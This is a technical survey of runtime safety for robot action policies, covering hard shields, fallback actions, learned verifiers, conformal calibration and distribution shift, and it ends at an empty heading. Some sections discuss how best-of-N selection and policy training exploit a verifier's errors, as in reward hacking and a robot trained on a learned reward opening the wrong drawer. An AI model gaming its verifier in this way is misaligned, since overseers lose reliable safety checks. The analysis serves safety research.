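| Configuration | Success | Collisions | Robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
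| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |

The learned score mainly helped the robot finish its task, while the shield mainly prevented collisions. The full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than the shield's alone (p ≈ 0.014). Its 3-point lead over ranking alone was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.29), as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Collisions are a better measure of the shield's contribution. Adding the shield to the ranking cut them from 9% to 3%, far too large a drop to be chance in samples of this size. Adding the ranking to the shield cut them only from 4% to 3%, which could easily be chance.

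Two of their other headline results concern the learned model alone, without the shield. A predictor built on another group's type of video features had a collision false-negative rate of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for their own predictor. This difference still doesn't fit the claim of matched recall. Removing the training term behind the 3.5-fold cut in calibration error lowered the complete system's success rate by only 2 points, which is within the noise.

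Three university teams have tested other hard filters since late 2025. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier filter that protects the whole arm and any object it holds. The team tested it with π0.5, a VLA policy, on simulated tasks with obstacles. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) samples possible joint positions around the current one, tests them for collisions in a simulator, and shrinks each action to fit inside a region that is very probably free of collisions. Its hardware test used a non-VLA policy trained on demonstrations without obstacles. PACS ran on a real arm in four combinations of policy and task. In one of them, a small VLA policy took blocks from a person's hand.

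| Test | Runs per condition | Runs with a collision or violation | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 1,600 | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, real arm | 120 | 100% → 0% | 79% → 80% |
| Beaudin and colleagues, real arm | 25 | 100% → 0% | 52% → 44% |

Each arrow runs from the unfiltered policy to the filtered one. Zero violations in 120 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%, and zero in 25 with a rate of up to 11% (95% confidence). In the PACS test, a violation means breaking the limits that PACS itself enforces. The unfiltered robot broke them in every run, but it did not necessarily hurt anyone.

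These teams still tested their own filters. Competitors' tests of *VLSA* are closer to independent evidence. *VLSA* (2025) introduced a barrier filter that developers can add to an existing VLA policy, and it protects only the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran it with their own way of counting collisions and found them in 27% of episodes, compared with 9% with their own filter. But *VLSA* completed more tasks, and the two filters were about equal in tasks completed without a collision (54% and 52%). *CarryOn* (2026) adapted *VLSA* to another VLA policy and reports violations in 42% of episodes, compared with 17% with its own geometric shield. Only 15% of episodes with that shield succeeded without a violation. Competitors have an interest in making *VLSA* look weak, but both tests suggest that hard filters reduce collisions in simulation without eliminating them.

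### When every candidate fails

If the shield rejects all the candidates, Zhong and colleagues give the robot four fallbacks, in this order:

1. Brake to a stop, using a manoeuvre that developers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Reverse to the last state that had a permitted action.
3. Ask the policy for more varied candidates over a shorter time span.
4. Call a person to take over.

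They say the robot tries these until one succeeds, and also that the safe stop, the first item, is always available. Taken literally, this means the robot would never try the others. Presumably it stops and then works through them.

Stopping first makes sense only where standing still is safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where it may not be. A metal object that touches both terminals of a charged battery short-circuits it. If the arm freezes with the object across the terminals, the current keeps flowing, so refusing the next action prolongs the harm, however accurate the verifier is.

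Cao and colleagues tested four backup actions in simulation, without modelling the electricity. They counted a hazard whenever the carried object came within 20 mm of both terminals. Each row covers 192 episodes with the same VLA policy, and the filters all used the same rule, which triggered within 10 mm of either terminal:

| Backup action | Task success | Episodes with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
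| No filter | 45% | 27% |
| Hold still | 15% | 5% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 44% | 2% |
| Smallest correction that passes | 45% | 16% |
| First acceptable candidate from a list | 52% | 36% |

Holding still lowered the success rate by about 30 points compared with retreating and was no safer. The smallest correction often left the object close to the limit, where it had more chances to drift into danger. In the last row, the filter chose the candidate closest to the policy's command that passed. Hazards were more common than with no filter, although that difference could be due to chance.

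Retreating can also keep the arm from finishing its task. In Beaudin and colleagues' system, the fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the region it estimates to be free. When they replaced this with a stop in simulation, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm froze near obstacles. On the real arm, though, the fallback and the policy sometimes pushed in opposite directions, and the arm moved back and forth without finishing. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with barrier filters, where repeated small corrections can hold the arm safely beside an obstacle without ever leading it around. It adds a preference for motions that follow a route past the obstacle and back to the task.

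PACS avoids some of this by slowing the arm along its intended path, which keeps the policy in situations covered by its training. In a task where a person and a robot picked blocks from the same table, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 43% for a barrier filter that pushed the arm aside.

A learned score can also choose the backup action. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) steer the robot in whichever direction raises a learned safety value, and they claim only empirical assurance. If the learned value is wrong in an unfamiliar scene, both the alarm and the recovery may be wrong.

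### Hazards missing from the check's model

A fixed check covers only the hazards that its developers wrote into it. A robot told to put a metal bowl in a microwave can do so while keeping every joint within its limits and avoiding every obstacle. A spilled liquid may not appear as an obstacle, and a hand hidden behind a box is missing from the map of occupied space. Developers could treat all unseen space as occupied, but then the robot would never reach behind anything. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and spilled liquid to future work. Zhong and colleagues list a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the arm's path after the check.

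Even for ordinary collisions, the guarantee depends on the measurements. Zhong and colleagues' shield allowed collisions in 4% of episodes on its own and in 7% when the robot chose permitted candidates at random. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact. When Cao and colleagues gave their filter the wrong size for the carried object, typically off by 10 mm, episodes with a hazard rose from 1.6% to 12%. These size errors had a greater effect than errors twice as large in the positions of the terminals, because a wrong size shifts every clearance in the same direction.

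A mathematical proof can also cover less than the claimed guarantee. *WBAG* (2026) proves that an ideal version of its barrier keeps the robot in the safe region, but the version that runs on the robot approximates the arm's motion and may relax the constraint when no exact solution exists. Beaudin and colleagues' sampling is meant to establish, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of the region's volume is in collision. This limits an action's chance of collision to 2% only if the action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. They consider that assumption reasonable, but a policy reaching for an object next to an obstacle may produce more actions in the dangerous part.

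A check without a learned safety score can still depend on learned perception. Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the item the robot should pick up, and delete that item from the map of obstacles so that the gripper can touch it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) separates targets from obstacles using the VLA policy's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image the policy is using. If either system mistakes a person's hand for the target, the filter will permit contact with it. Developers must therefore test how often perception makes this mistake, so they still face much of the problem of estimating error rates in new scenes.

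### Adding a learned veto

Developers can require an action to pass both a fixed check and a learned one. The fixed check handles collisions and speed, and the learned verifier handles spills, fragile objects and other hazards that are hard to write as rules. UNISafe combines two learned vetoes in a similar way. Under Zhong and colleagues' ranking, the robot will execute a permitted action with a high predicted risk if the alternatives rank even lower, so the ranking is not a veto. To make the robot refuse such an action, developers need a threshold on the learned score and a method for setting it.

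A stack accepts no more unsafe actions than either check would alone, but it can refuse more safe ones. If one check refuses 10% of safe actions and the other refuses 20%, the stack refuses between 20% and 30%, depending on how much they overlap. A stack also can't catch a hazard that both checks miss, such as a hand hidden from every camera.

Developers should set the learned verifier's threshold using unsafe actions that pass the fixed check. Suppose a policy proposes 500 unsafe actions, of which 400 would cause collisions and 100 would cause spills. The verifier accepts ten of them, all spills, so its false-accept rate is 2%. If the fixed check removes every collision, the verifier judges only the 100 spills, and its false-accept rate rises to 10%. The robot is no less safe than before, but the 2% figure would understate the false-accept rate fivefold for the hazards that now depend on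 the verifier.

### What safety standards measure

Robot safety standards set limits in physical units, which suit a fixed check better than a learned score. PACS follows two approaches from ISO/TS 15066:2016, a specification for robots that share space with people. The first requires the robot to stop before contact, and the second permits contact too weak to cause pain or injury. For the second, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues used energy limits from earlier research: 0.265 joules for striking a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that could be clamped, and 0.001 joules for an eye.

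ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for robot safety functions, means a probability of less than one in a million per hour. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, uses these levels. Neither standard gives an acceptable false-accept rate for a learned verifier.

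In the familiar scenes of the invented example, the verifier accepted ten unsafe actions among 10,000 candidates. At one decision per second, that is roughly 3.6 accepted unsafe actions an hour. Reducing this to less than one per million hours, with 5% of proposals still unsafe, would require a false-accept rate below about 0.0000006%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require testing the verifier on more than 500 million independent unsafe actions without it accepting any.

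The failure rate in ISO 13849-1 isn't directly comparable to a verifier's false-accept rate, because it mainly describes hardware failures, and a verifier can accept an unsafe action when all its hardware is working. Also, not every accepted unsafe action injures someone. But the gap between the two rates explains why a developer would rather base a safety claim on a verified braking system than on a 2% false-accept rate.

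As adopted in 2023, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a verifier that stops learning before it is installed. The regulation sets no numerical failure rate for such components, so meeting a particular false-accept target would not by itself establish compliance.

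## Whether the promised rate covers the action the robot executes

A fixed check tests the motion the robot is about to make, whereas a 2% false-accept rate is the chance that the verifier accepts one unsafe action drawn at random from the same source as the calibration set. Mootz and colleagues, for example, state their bound for one new action. But a robot may choose among many candidate actions at each of hundreds of steps in a task, and every unsafe candidate is another chance for a false accept.

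### Sixteen candidates and twenty proposals

Suppose a policy proposes $K$ candidates, all of them unsafe, and the verifier accepts each with probability $\delta$, independently of the others. It refuses them all with probability $(1-\delta)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-\delta)^K.$$

If a verifier has a false-accept rate of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 unsafe candidates passes is 27.6%. The chance is the same whether the robot scores all 16 at once and takes the lowest score or draws them one at a time until one passes. With five draws, the limit in the resampling loop of Sun and colleagues, it is 9.6%.

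The same formula applies to a whole task. If a task takes 400 decisions, with one proposal each, and 5% of the proposals are unsafe, the verifier checks 20 unsafe proposals. The chance that it accepts at least one is 33%. If each of those 20 decisions instead had 16 unsafe candidates, the chance would be 99.8%.

Real errors are rarely independent, because whatever misleads the verifier about one candidate often misleads it about the next. Each row below has the same 2% false-accept rate for a random unsafe action:

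| Pattern of errors | At least one of 16 unsafe candidates passes | At least one of 20 unsafe proposals passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.6% | 33% |
| Concentrated in one scene out of ten | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Identical for the whole group | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, the verifier accepts 20% of unsafe actions in one scene out of ten and none in the others, and the whole task takes place in a single scene. In the bottom row, it accepts either every action in a group or none. The worst case is slightly worse than independence. If the verifier never accepted two unsafe actions from the same group, the figures would be 32% and 40%, which are 16 and 20 times 2%.

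A calibration set with one unsafe action per scene or episode, like the one Mootz and colleagues used, can't show which row applies because it leaves out how errors cluster.

Candidates probably cluster a lot. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) find in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* that fine-tuning a policy on a task makes its samples nearly identical. They summarise the similarity of $M$ candidates with the index $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. For 16 candidates with a correlation of 0.9, the index is 1.1. It measures how alike the motions are, not how many independent errors the verifier can make, but near-copies will usually get near-identical scores. Bolla's verifiers, which judged the situation much better than the action, would also tend to accept or refuse a whole set together.

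When the 16 candidates are near-copies, the risk stays closer to 2%, but the set seldom contains a safe alternative to a bad action, so there is little reason to sample 16.

### Verifiers that always pick a winner

Best-of-$K$ selection means sampling $K$ candidates and executing the one with the best score. Developers use it mainly to make robots more successful, and several systems differ in where the score comes from:

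- RoboMonkey, by Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, samples a few actions from the policy and fits a bell curve to their movements. It draws the candidates from that curve, and a vision-language model scores each one. The model learned from pairs of actions, with the one closer to an expert's action marked as better.
- V-GPS, by Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, scores candidates with a value function, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The robot takes the top candidate or draws one at random with better candidates favoured.
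- Park and colleagues train DIVER on successful and failed runs, with extra weight on moments when the policy's candidates differ most.
- TokenPB needs no separate verifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, train the policy to estimate how probable each candidate would be in expert demonstrations.

These methods improve performance. RoboMonkey raised success by 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, and TokenPB raised it by 17 points in its real-world tests. But none of the four can reject every candidate. If all 16 candidates would knock over a glass, the robot still executes the one with the best score. The theory behind TokenPB measures the loss from a choice relative to the best candidate in the set, so picking the mildest of 16 collisions has zero loss.

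A threshold would let the robot stop, but it would have to be set for the selected candidate. That candidate has an unusually good score, either because it is better or because the verifier scores it too favorably.

### What happens as the robot samples more

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 60 simulated tasks with obstacles and human hands. Their verifier was a second copy of the simulator with deliberate errors, such as random errors of about 10 cm in predicted object positions, so they could check each choice against the correct simulator.

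In one test, they kept only the candidates that the flawed verifier predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the best predicted progress. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 at the same saved decisions increased unsafe choices from 95 to 161 and reduced the decisions with no candidate predicted to be safe from 268 to zero. Some of the additional unsafe choices may come from those 268 decisions, where a robot with five candidates would have stopped but a robot with 75 found one that passed the verifier.

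Sampling still helped overall, because more candidates make a safe one more likely. Going from 1 candidate (no selection) to 75 cut the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with a perfect one, so the verifiers' errors removed most of the benefit. Some groups of tasks got worse. In the hardest human-safety tasks, one kind of error raised the share from 10% at 30 candidates to 18% at 75, though Khattar and colleagues picked that example after seeing the results, and each figure covers only 50 episodes.

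Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, partly remedies this. At the best settings, it lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and from 9.5% to 7.2% under two kinds of error in the simulated physics. With the errors in object position, it lowered them only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Khattar and colleagues point out that no rule based on the verifier's predictions can remove an unsafe action the verifier predicts is safe.

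Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive how large the effect can get. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across $N$ candidates. If the robot always executes the top candidate, the scorer can overstate that candidate's advantage over the average one by as much as

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}.$$

In the worst case, where the scorer overrates the chosen candidate and treats all the others alike, the error is 3.9 times $\sigma_e$ for 16 candidates and about 16 times for 256. The top candidate's predicted advantage grows much more slowly with the number of candidates $N$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ if the scores follow a bell curve, so with enough candidates the worst-case error exceeds the predicted gain.

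Their experiments came close to this. They trained scorers on preferences between recorded motions and used a planner to search for high-scoring motions. Searching harder cut the true task return by up to 76%, even though the scorers matched 75% to 97% of held-out labels. In a separate best-of-$N$ test, selection did worse than executing a single noisy action once there were 16 candidates. These tests measured task performance, not safety, but they show why good accuracy on ordinary actions is weak evidence of accuracy on the actions a search selects.

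### Calibrating on decisions and episodes

The simplest correction is to divide the target rate by the number of candidates. The chance that at least one of 16 unsafe candidates passes can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, so a 0.125% false-accept rate for each keeps the total at or below 2%, even if the errors are correlated. But the rank rule then needs at least 799 unsafe actions instead of 49. If the errors mostly occur together, the threshold is also much stricter than necessary.

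Calibrating on whole candidate sets avoids both problems. At each calibration decision, the developers generate $K$ candidates, exactly as the robot will, and label all of them. For each set with at least one unsafe candidate, they record $m_i$, the lowest score among the unsafe ones. They then apply the rank rule to $m_1,\dots,m_n$. In a new set from the same source, the lowest unsafe score falls below the threshold with probability at most $\delta$, and otherwise no unsafe candidate passes.

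A 2% bound needs only 49 such sets. It holds whether the errors are independent or shared, and however the robot chooses among the candidates that pass, for instance by predicted task progress. However, someone has to label every candidate, which is practical in a simulator like Bolla's but not on a physical robot, where only one candidate per decision can run.

Calibrating on the selected action needs only one label per decision. The developers let the robot select as usual, execute the selected action without a threshold, and keep the scores of the actions that turn out to be unsafe. This bound depends on the selection rule, and its percentage is a share of the unsafe actions selected, rather than of the decisions with an unsafe candidate. Suppose 1,000 decisions include at least one unsafe candidate, and in 200 of them the robot selects an unsafe action because it has the lowest score.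 A 2% target for candidate sets allows an unsafe candidate to pass in about 20 decisions, while a 2% target for selected unsafe actions allows the robot to execute about four of those 200 actions.

To make a promise about whole tasks, developers can record the lowest score among the unsafe proposals in each episode and apply the rank rule to those lowest scores. In an episode with unsafe proposals, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of them is then at most $\delta$. If 30% of episodes contain unsafe proposals and $\delta$ is 2%, the verifier accepts an unsafe action in at most 0.6% of all episodes.

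If an episode includes 20 independent unsafe proposals, keeping the chance of accepting any of them to 2% requires a false-accept rate of about 0.1% per action. Stricter targets can make a filter refuse more safe actions. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, even the best filter refused 16% of safe actions at a 2% target and 28% at a 0.2% target.

Episode calibration is also circular, because each refusal changes what happens next. If developers record episodes without the filter, the robot will reach different situations once the filter is on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its system, which switches between an ordinary controller and a safe one, can switch differently during calibration than in use, which may break exchangeability. Developers can record episodes with the filter running, but changing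 the threshold afterward changes the episodes again, so they need to test the final threshold on fresh episodes.

The threshold also needs recalibrating whenever the number of candidates changes. Suppose a threshold keeps the chance of accepting any of four independent unsafe candidates at 2%. If the robot later samples 16 such candidates, the chance rises to 7.8%. A change in the source of the candidates can also make recalibration necessary. Zhao, Ye and colleagues modified a policy's training so that its candidates spread out seven times as far, and success went up. But if a threshold had been calibrated on nearly identical candidates, its bound on the chance of accepting an unsafe one would no longer be valid, even though the verifier hadn't changed.

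### BOKBO: deciding when the best candidate is still too risky

BOKBO, a system by Singh and colleagues, adds a threshold to best-of-$K$ selection. Their May 2026 preprint reports only simulated experiments. The system creates eight candidates by adding random noise to one action chunk, then selects one. A small network estimates whether the selected chunk will exceed a force limit. The network's inputs are image features from two cameras, the robot's joint state, the task's identity, the selected chunk and the original chunk. If the network's score is above the threshold, the robot abstains.

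Each calibration example is a whole decision, with its selected action, score and outcome. BOKBO therefore calibrates on the action that the robot would execute, which is the right response to the selection effect.

The force limit for each task is

$$\max(50\text{ N},\; F_{99}+10\text{ N}),$$

where $F_{99}$ is the 99th percentile of the peak force in expert demonstrations. These limits are what lowered the reported violation rate from 45% to 8.6%. They require a reasonable number of demonstrations. With 25 per task, the limits were within 8% of those from 50 demonstrations, but with five they were off by 23% on average.

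The limits also seem to depend on which policy is running. When Singh and colleagues switched from OpenVLA-OFT to π0-FAST, the limit for butter rose from 260 to 323 newtons, which they attribute to how firmly π0-FAST grips. A limit taken purely from expert demonstrations shouldn't change with the policy. If it does, a policy that presses harder is allowed more force before its actions count as unsafe.

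With a 5% target and 250 groups of five decisions, BOKBO compared as follows with the alternatives:

| Method | Executed actions over the force limit | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 8.6% | 100% |
| Threshold tuned on held-out data, no guarantee | 3.4% | 79% |
| BOKBO | 3.1% | 80% |
| Perfect abstention | 0% | 91% |

BOKBO and the tuned threshold typically give similar results, but BOKBO is more consistent. Across random splits of the data, the 95th percentile of its violation rate was 6.1%, compared with 14.3% for the tuned threshold.

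The false-accept rate is less impressive. If 3.1% of the executed 80% were unsafe, those actions made up 2.5% of all decisions. Since 8.6% of the selected actions were unsafe before verification, the verifier accepted about 29% of the unsafe actions and refused about 15% of the safe ones. The 8.6% baseline is uncertain because the paper gives it as the rate both for all candidates and for the selected ones, which would mean that choosing among eight candidates prevented no violations. The per-task rates average only 4.9%, and with that baseline the verifier would have accepted about half of the unsafe actions.

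Singh and colleagues also write that BOKBO achieves 87% of the safety improvement available from perfect abstention, but going from 8.6% to 3.1% is 64% of the way to zero.

### Disagreement that measured only the noise

Singh and colleagues tested abstaining when the candidates disagree, instead of using a learned verifier. In what is probably the paper's most useful result, disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise they had added and almost none (−0.007) with force violations. The policy's confidence in its action did little better, at −0.053.

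The reason is simple arithmetic. BOKBO creates each candidate as $a_k = a_0 + \sigma\xi_k$, where $a_0$ is the policy's action, $\xi_k$ is a random draw and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The difference between two candidates is

$$a_j - a_k = \sigma(\xi_j-\xi_k).$$

The policy's action cancels out, so disagreement depends on the noise level and the random samples drawn, not on the scene. Doubling the noise doubles the disagreement even if the policy's confidence stays the same.

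The learned verifier's score had a correlation of 0.38 in absolute value with violations and only 0.14 with the noise level. (The paper prints the 0.38 with a minus sign, although its rule treats low scores as safe.) When Singh and colleagues instead varied the candidates by sampling the policy's action tokens more randomly, disagreement became somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.40 with the sampling temperature and 0.20 in absolute value with violations.

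The warning therefore applies to noise added from outside the policy. RoboMonkey is a mixed case because it fits its bell curve to several samples from the policy, so the curve's width partly reflects the policy's own uncertainty.

### A theorem about the wrong rate

Let $s_i$ be the score of the selected action at calibration decision $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if that action breaks the force limit. With $n$ calibration decisions and a target of $\varepsilon$, BOKBO's threshold $\tau$ must satisfy

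$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\le\tau \text{ and } v_i=1] \le \varepsilon-\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The left side counts decisions that are both executed and unsafe, as a share of all decisions. Conformal risk control can bound that share. The theorem in the paper, however, claims a bound on the unsafe share of executed actions, which is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{executed})=\frac{P(\text{executed and unsafe})}{P(\text{executed})}.$$

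The proof uses the standard argument to bound the numerator, but then presents the result as a bound on the whole fraction. This is why a 5% target can allow the 6.4% unsafe share calculated earlier.

A threshold can meet its target even when the verifier's scores are random. Suppose 8.6% of selected actions are unsafe and the robot executes a random 58% of decisions. Then 5% of all decisions are executed and unsafe, which meets the target, but 8.6% of the executed actions are still unsafe, the same as with no verifier.

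Learn then Test could bound the unsafe share directly. Alternatively, Singh and colleagues could keep their threshold and claim only the bound on all decisions, which is legitimate if a robot makes a fixed number of decisions per task.

The printed formula has another error. It selects the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition, which would refuse every action, when it should select the largest. Even the corrected formula doesn't match the reported results. With 375 calibration decisions and a 5% target, it could accept up to 17 unsafe actions, or 4.5% of decisions, but the results imply about 2.5%. The software may use a more cautious rule than the paper describes.

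That would help explain why the experimental results are better than the theorem justifies. The unsafe share of executed actions stayed at or below 5% on 94% of random splits, but those splits may be an easy test. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned individual decisions to the training, calibration and test sets. The five decisions in each group appear to differ mainly in noise level, so closely related decisions could end up in different sets.

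BOKBO's guarantee also covers only a single decision. If 3.1% of executed actions are unsafe, ten independent executed actions have a 27% chance of including at least one violation.

### When the candidates come from somewhere else

Singh and colleagues tested BOKBO on decisions that differed from the calibration data. These results use a smaller experiment with 50 groups of decisions, so the first row differs slightly from the results above:

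| Test condition | Executed actions over the limit (median) | Splits within 5% | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher policy temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The calibration data covered noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, and the last row used 0.25. Violations more than tripled, to about the rate with no abstention, and the robot executed more decisions than before even though the candidates were more dangerous. At a noise level of 0.21, the median was already 5.4%, and at 0.30 it was 11.2%. Since developers choose the noise level, they can avoid this failure by calibrating over a wider range than the robot will use, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

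They describe the bound as met in the other three tests because the median violation rate stayed below 5%, but in each test about one split in five exceeded the limit. They judge tasks left out of training even more generously. The median violation rates there were all above 5%, at 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup, yet they count the bound as met on two of the three.

Whether the error rate stays within the limit also depends on the policy that proposes the actions. When Singh and colleagues applied a verifier trained on OpenVLA-OFT's candidates directly to π0-FAST's, only 42% of splits stayed within the limit. With a verifier trained and calibrated for π0-FAST, 84% did.

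Changing the number of candidates did not cause this problem. Median violations were 3.4% with four candidates, 2.7% with eight and 2.2% with 16. But these appear to be separate experiments, each with its own calibration, so they don't show what happens if a robot calibrated with four candidates later samples 16.

The average over tasks doesn't show how much the results varied between them. With one threshold for all tasks, executed actions broke the limit 12.4% of the time for ketchup and 10.3% for tomato sauce, but only 1.8% for the five easiest tasks combined. With group-wise calibration, the worst task stayed within the limit in 93% of splits, up from 71%, but the share of decisions executed fell from 80% to 74%.

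### Searching for actions the verifier wrongly accepts

Training a policy to raise a verifier's score is a much more thorough search for the verifier's mistakes than best-of-$K$ selection. Wan and colleagues surveyed work up to early July 2026 and found no robotics work that had searched a learned verifier for candidates it wrongly accepts. They list such a search among the measurements developers should report.

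Some of that work has since appeared. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the score from a learned reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true record of success raised only the success rate. On a real Franka arm, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before Robometer training to 24.2% after.

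Before training, Robometer distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Most of those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Its AUROC was only 0.539 for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer runs. Training replaced easy failures with both successes and wrong-drawer runs, because both scored well. A threshold calibrated on the original policy's failures would therefore have been based mostly on easy cases, while the trained policy produced far more wrong-drawer runs.

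Bakshi and Bose also searched learned scorers, and Khattar and colleagues searched a simulator with known errors. None of the three projects measured how often a learned safety verifier with a fixed threshold accepts unsafe actions when a search chooses the actions.

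## Whether a threshold holds in scenes unlike those used to set it

Moving the robot to another room can also make unsafe actions score lower than those in the calibration set, even without any search for the verifier's mistakes. The bound that Mootz and colleagues prove requires the calibration hazards to be exchangeable with the hazards the robot meets in use, and nothing ensures this for a kitchen the developers have never visited.

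### How far 2% can drift

Let $P$ be the distribution of unsafe actions' scores in the calibration scenes and $Q$ their distribution in the new scene. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of scores:

$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

"All scores below the threshold $\tau$" is one such set, so

$$Q(s<\tau) \le P(s<\tau) + d.$$

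Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most $\delta$, so the false-accept rate in the new scene can reach $\delta + d$. If $\delta$ is 2% and $d$ is 0.13, that is 15%, the rate in the first section's hypothetical new scene. The rate reaches 15% if 13 of every 100 unsafe actions drop from above the threshold to below it while the rest keep their scores.

The distance $d$ compares scores rather than images, so repainting a wall may leave it near zero despite changing thousands of pixels, while adding a single wine glass could make it large. It also increases whether scores rise or fall. If every unsafe action scored higher in the new scene, $d$ could be close to 1 even though the false-accept rate would fall, so $\delta + d$ is a worst case rather than a forecast.

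Stricter targets don't help much in that worst case, since cutting $\delta$ from 2% to 0.1% lowers the limit only from 15% to 13.1%. A threshold with 95% confidence has the same weakness, because the confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the examples drawn from the old scenes. The inequality also applies to monitors calibrated on successful runs, whose false-alarm rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between old and new successful runs.

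Developers can't measure $d$ without unsafe actions from the new scene, and if they had enough of those, they could calibrate the threshold on them directly. The remedies therefore rely on either an assumption about the new scene or feedback from it.

### Reweighting the calibration set

Sometimes the hazards are familiar but their mix has changed. Importance-weighted conformal calibration gives each unsafe calibration action $i$ a weight $w_i$. This is the share of such actions among unsafe actions in the new scenes, divided by their share in the calibration set. If a new candidate has weight $w$, its threshold is the highest calibration score $\tau$ for which

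$$\frac{w+\sum_{i:\,s_i<\tau}w_i}{w+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}\le\delta.$$

This is the ordinary rank rule when all weights equal 1. When the weights are correct, the probability that a new unsafe action lands at a given place in the ranking is proportional to the weight at that place, so the earlier proof still applies.

The cost is a smaller set of useful examples, which the effective sample size measures roughly:

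$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose 10 of 598 unsafe calibration actions involve glass, but half of the unsafe actions in the new kitchen do. Each glass action gets a weight of 29.9 and every other action a weight of 0.51. The effective sample size is 39, below the 49 that a 2% target requires. A new glass action's own weight is 4.8% of the total, above the 2% target, so no threshold satisfies the formula and the robot must refuse every action with glass. With 30 glass actions among the 598, the effective sample size would be 114 and the robot could accept some glass actions.

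Developers can estimate the weights without safety labels by training a classifier to tell old scenes and actions from new ones. The classifier's odds give the ratio for safe and unsafe actions together. If the same action in the same scene is equally likely to be unsafe in the old and new data, the ratio for unsafe actions differs from this one only by a constant factor, which cancels in the formula.

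This weighting is difficult with camera images because a classifier could tell the two kitchens apart by the colour of their tiles and give nearly every calibration action a weight near zero. Developers can avoid this by weighting on a few features, such as the kind of object, but they must then assume that unsafe actions involving glass, for example, get similar scores in both kitchens. Weighting also cannot account for hazards that are missing from the calibration set.

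### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

A developer who can't estimate the new mix can instead state a limit on the shift and choose a threshold that holds for anything within it. The adjustment depends on how the developer states the limit. For an overall target of 2%:

| Assumption about unsafe actions in the new scene | Adjustment | Fewest unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most 0.01 | Calibrate at $\delta - d$ = 1% | 99 |
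| No set of scores is more than 10 times as probable as before | Calibrate at $\delta/10$ = 0.2% | 499 |
| No action's score falls by more than $\varepsilon$ | Lower the threshold by $\varepsilon$ | 49 |

The first adjustment is useless for large shifts, since a total variation of 0.02 or more uses up the whole allowance. The second works for larger shifts, as long as they don't produce scores that were impossible before. But a target ten times as strict makes the robot refuse more safe actions, as in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues.

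The third is the easiest to study in a simulator. Developers can replay the same unsafe actions under dimmer lights or with a moved camera, and record the largest drop in score. The result covers only the changes they tried. For all three, developers can't tell from the calibration data whether the stated limit is right, and a limit generous enough to be safe may make the robot refuse almost every action.

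### Moving the threshold after errors

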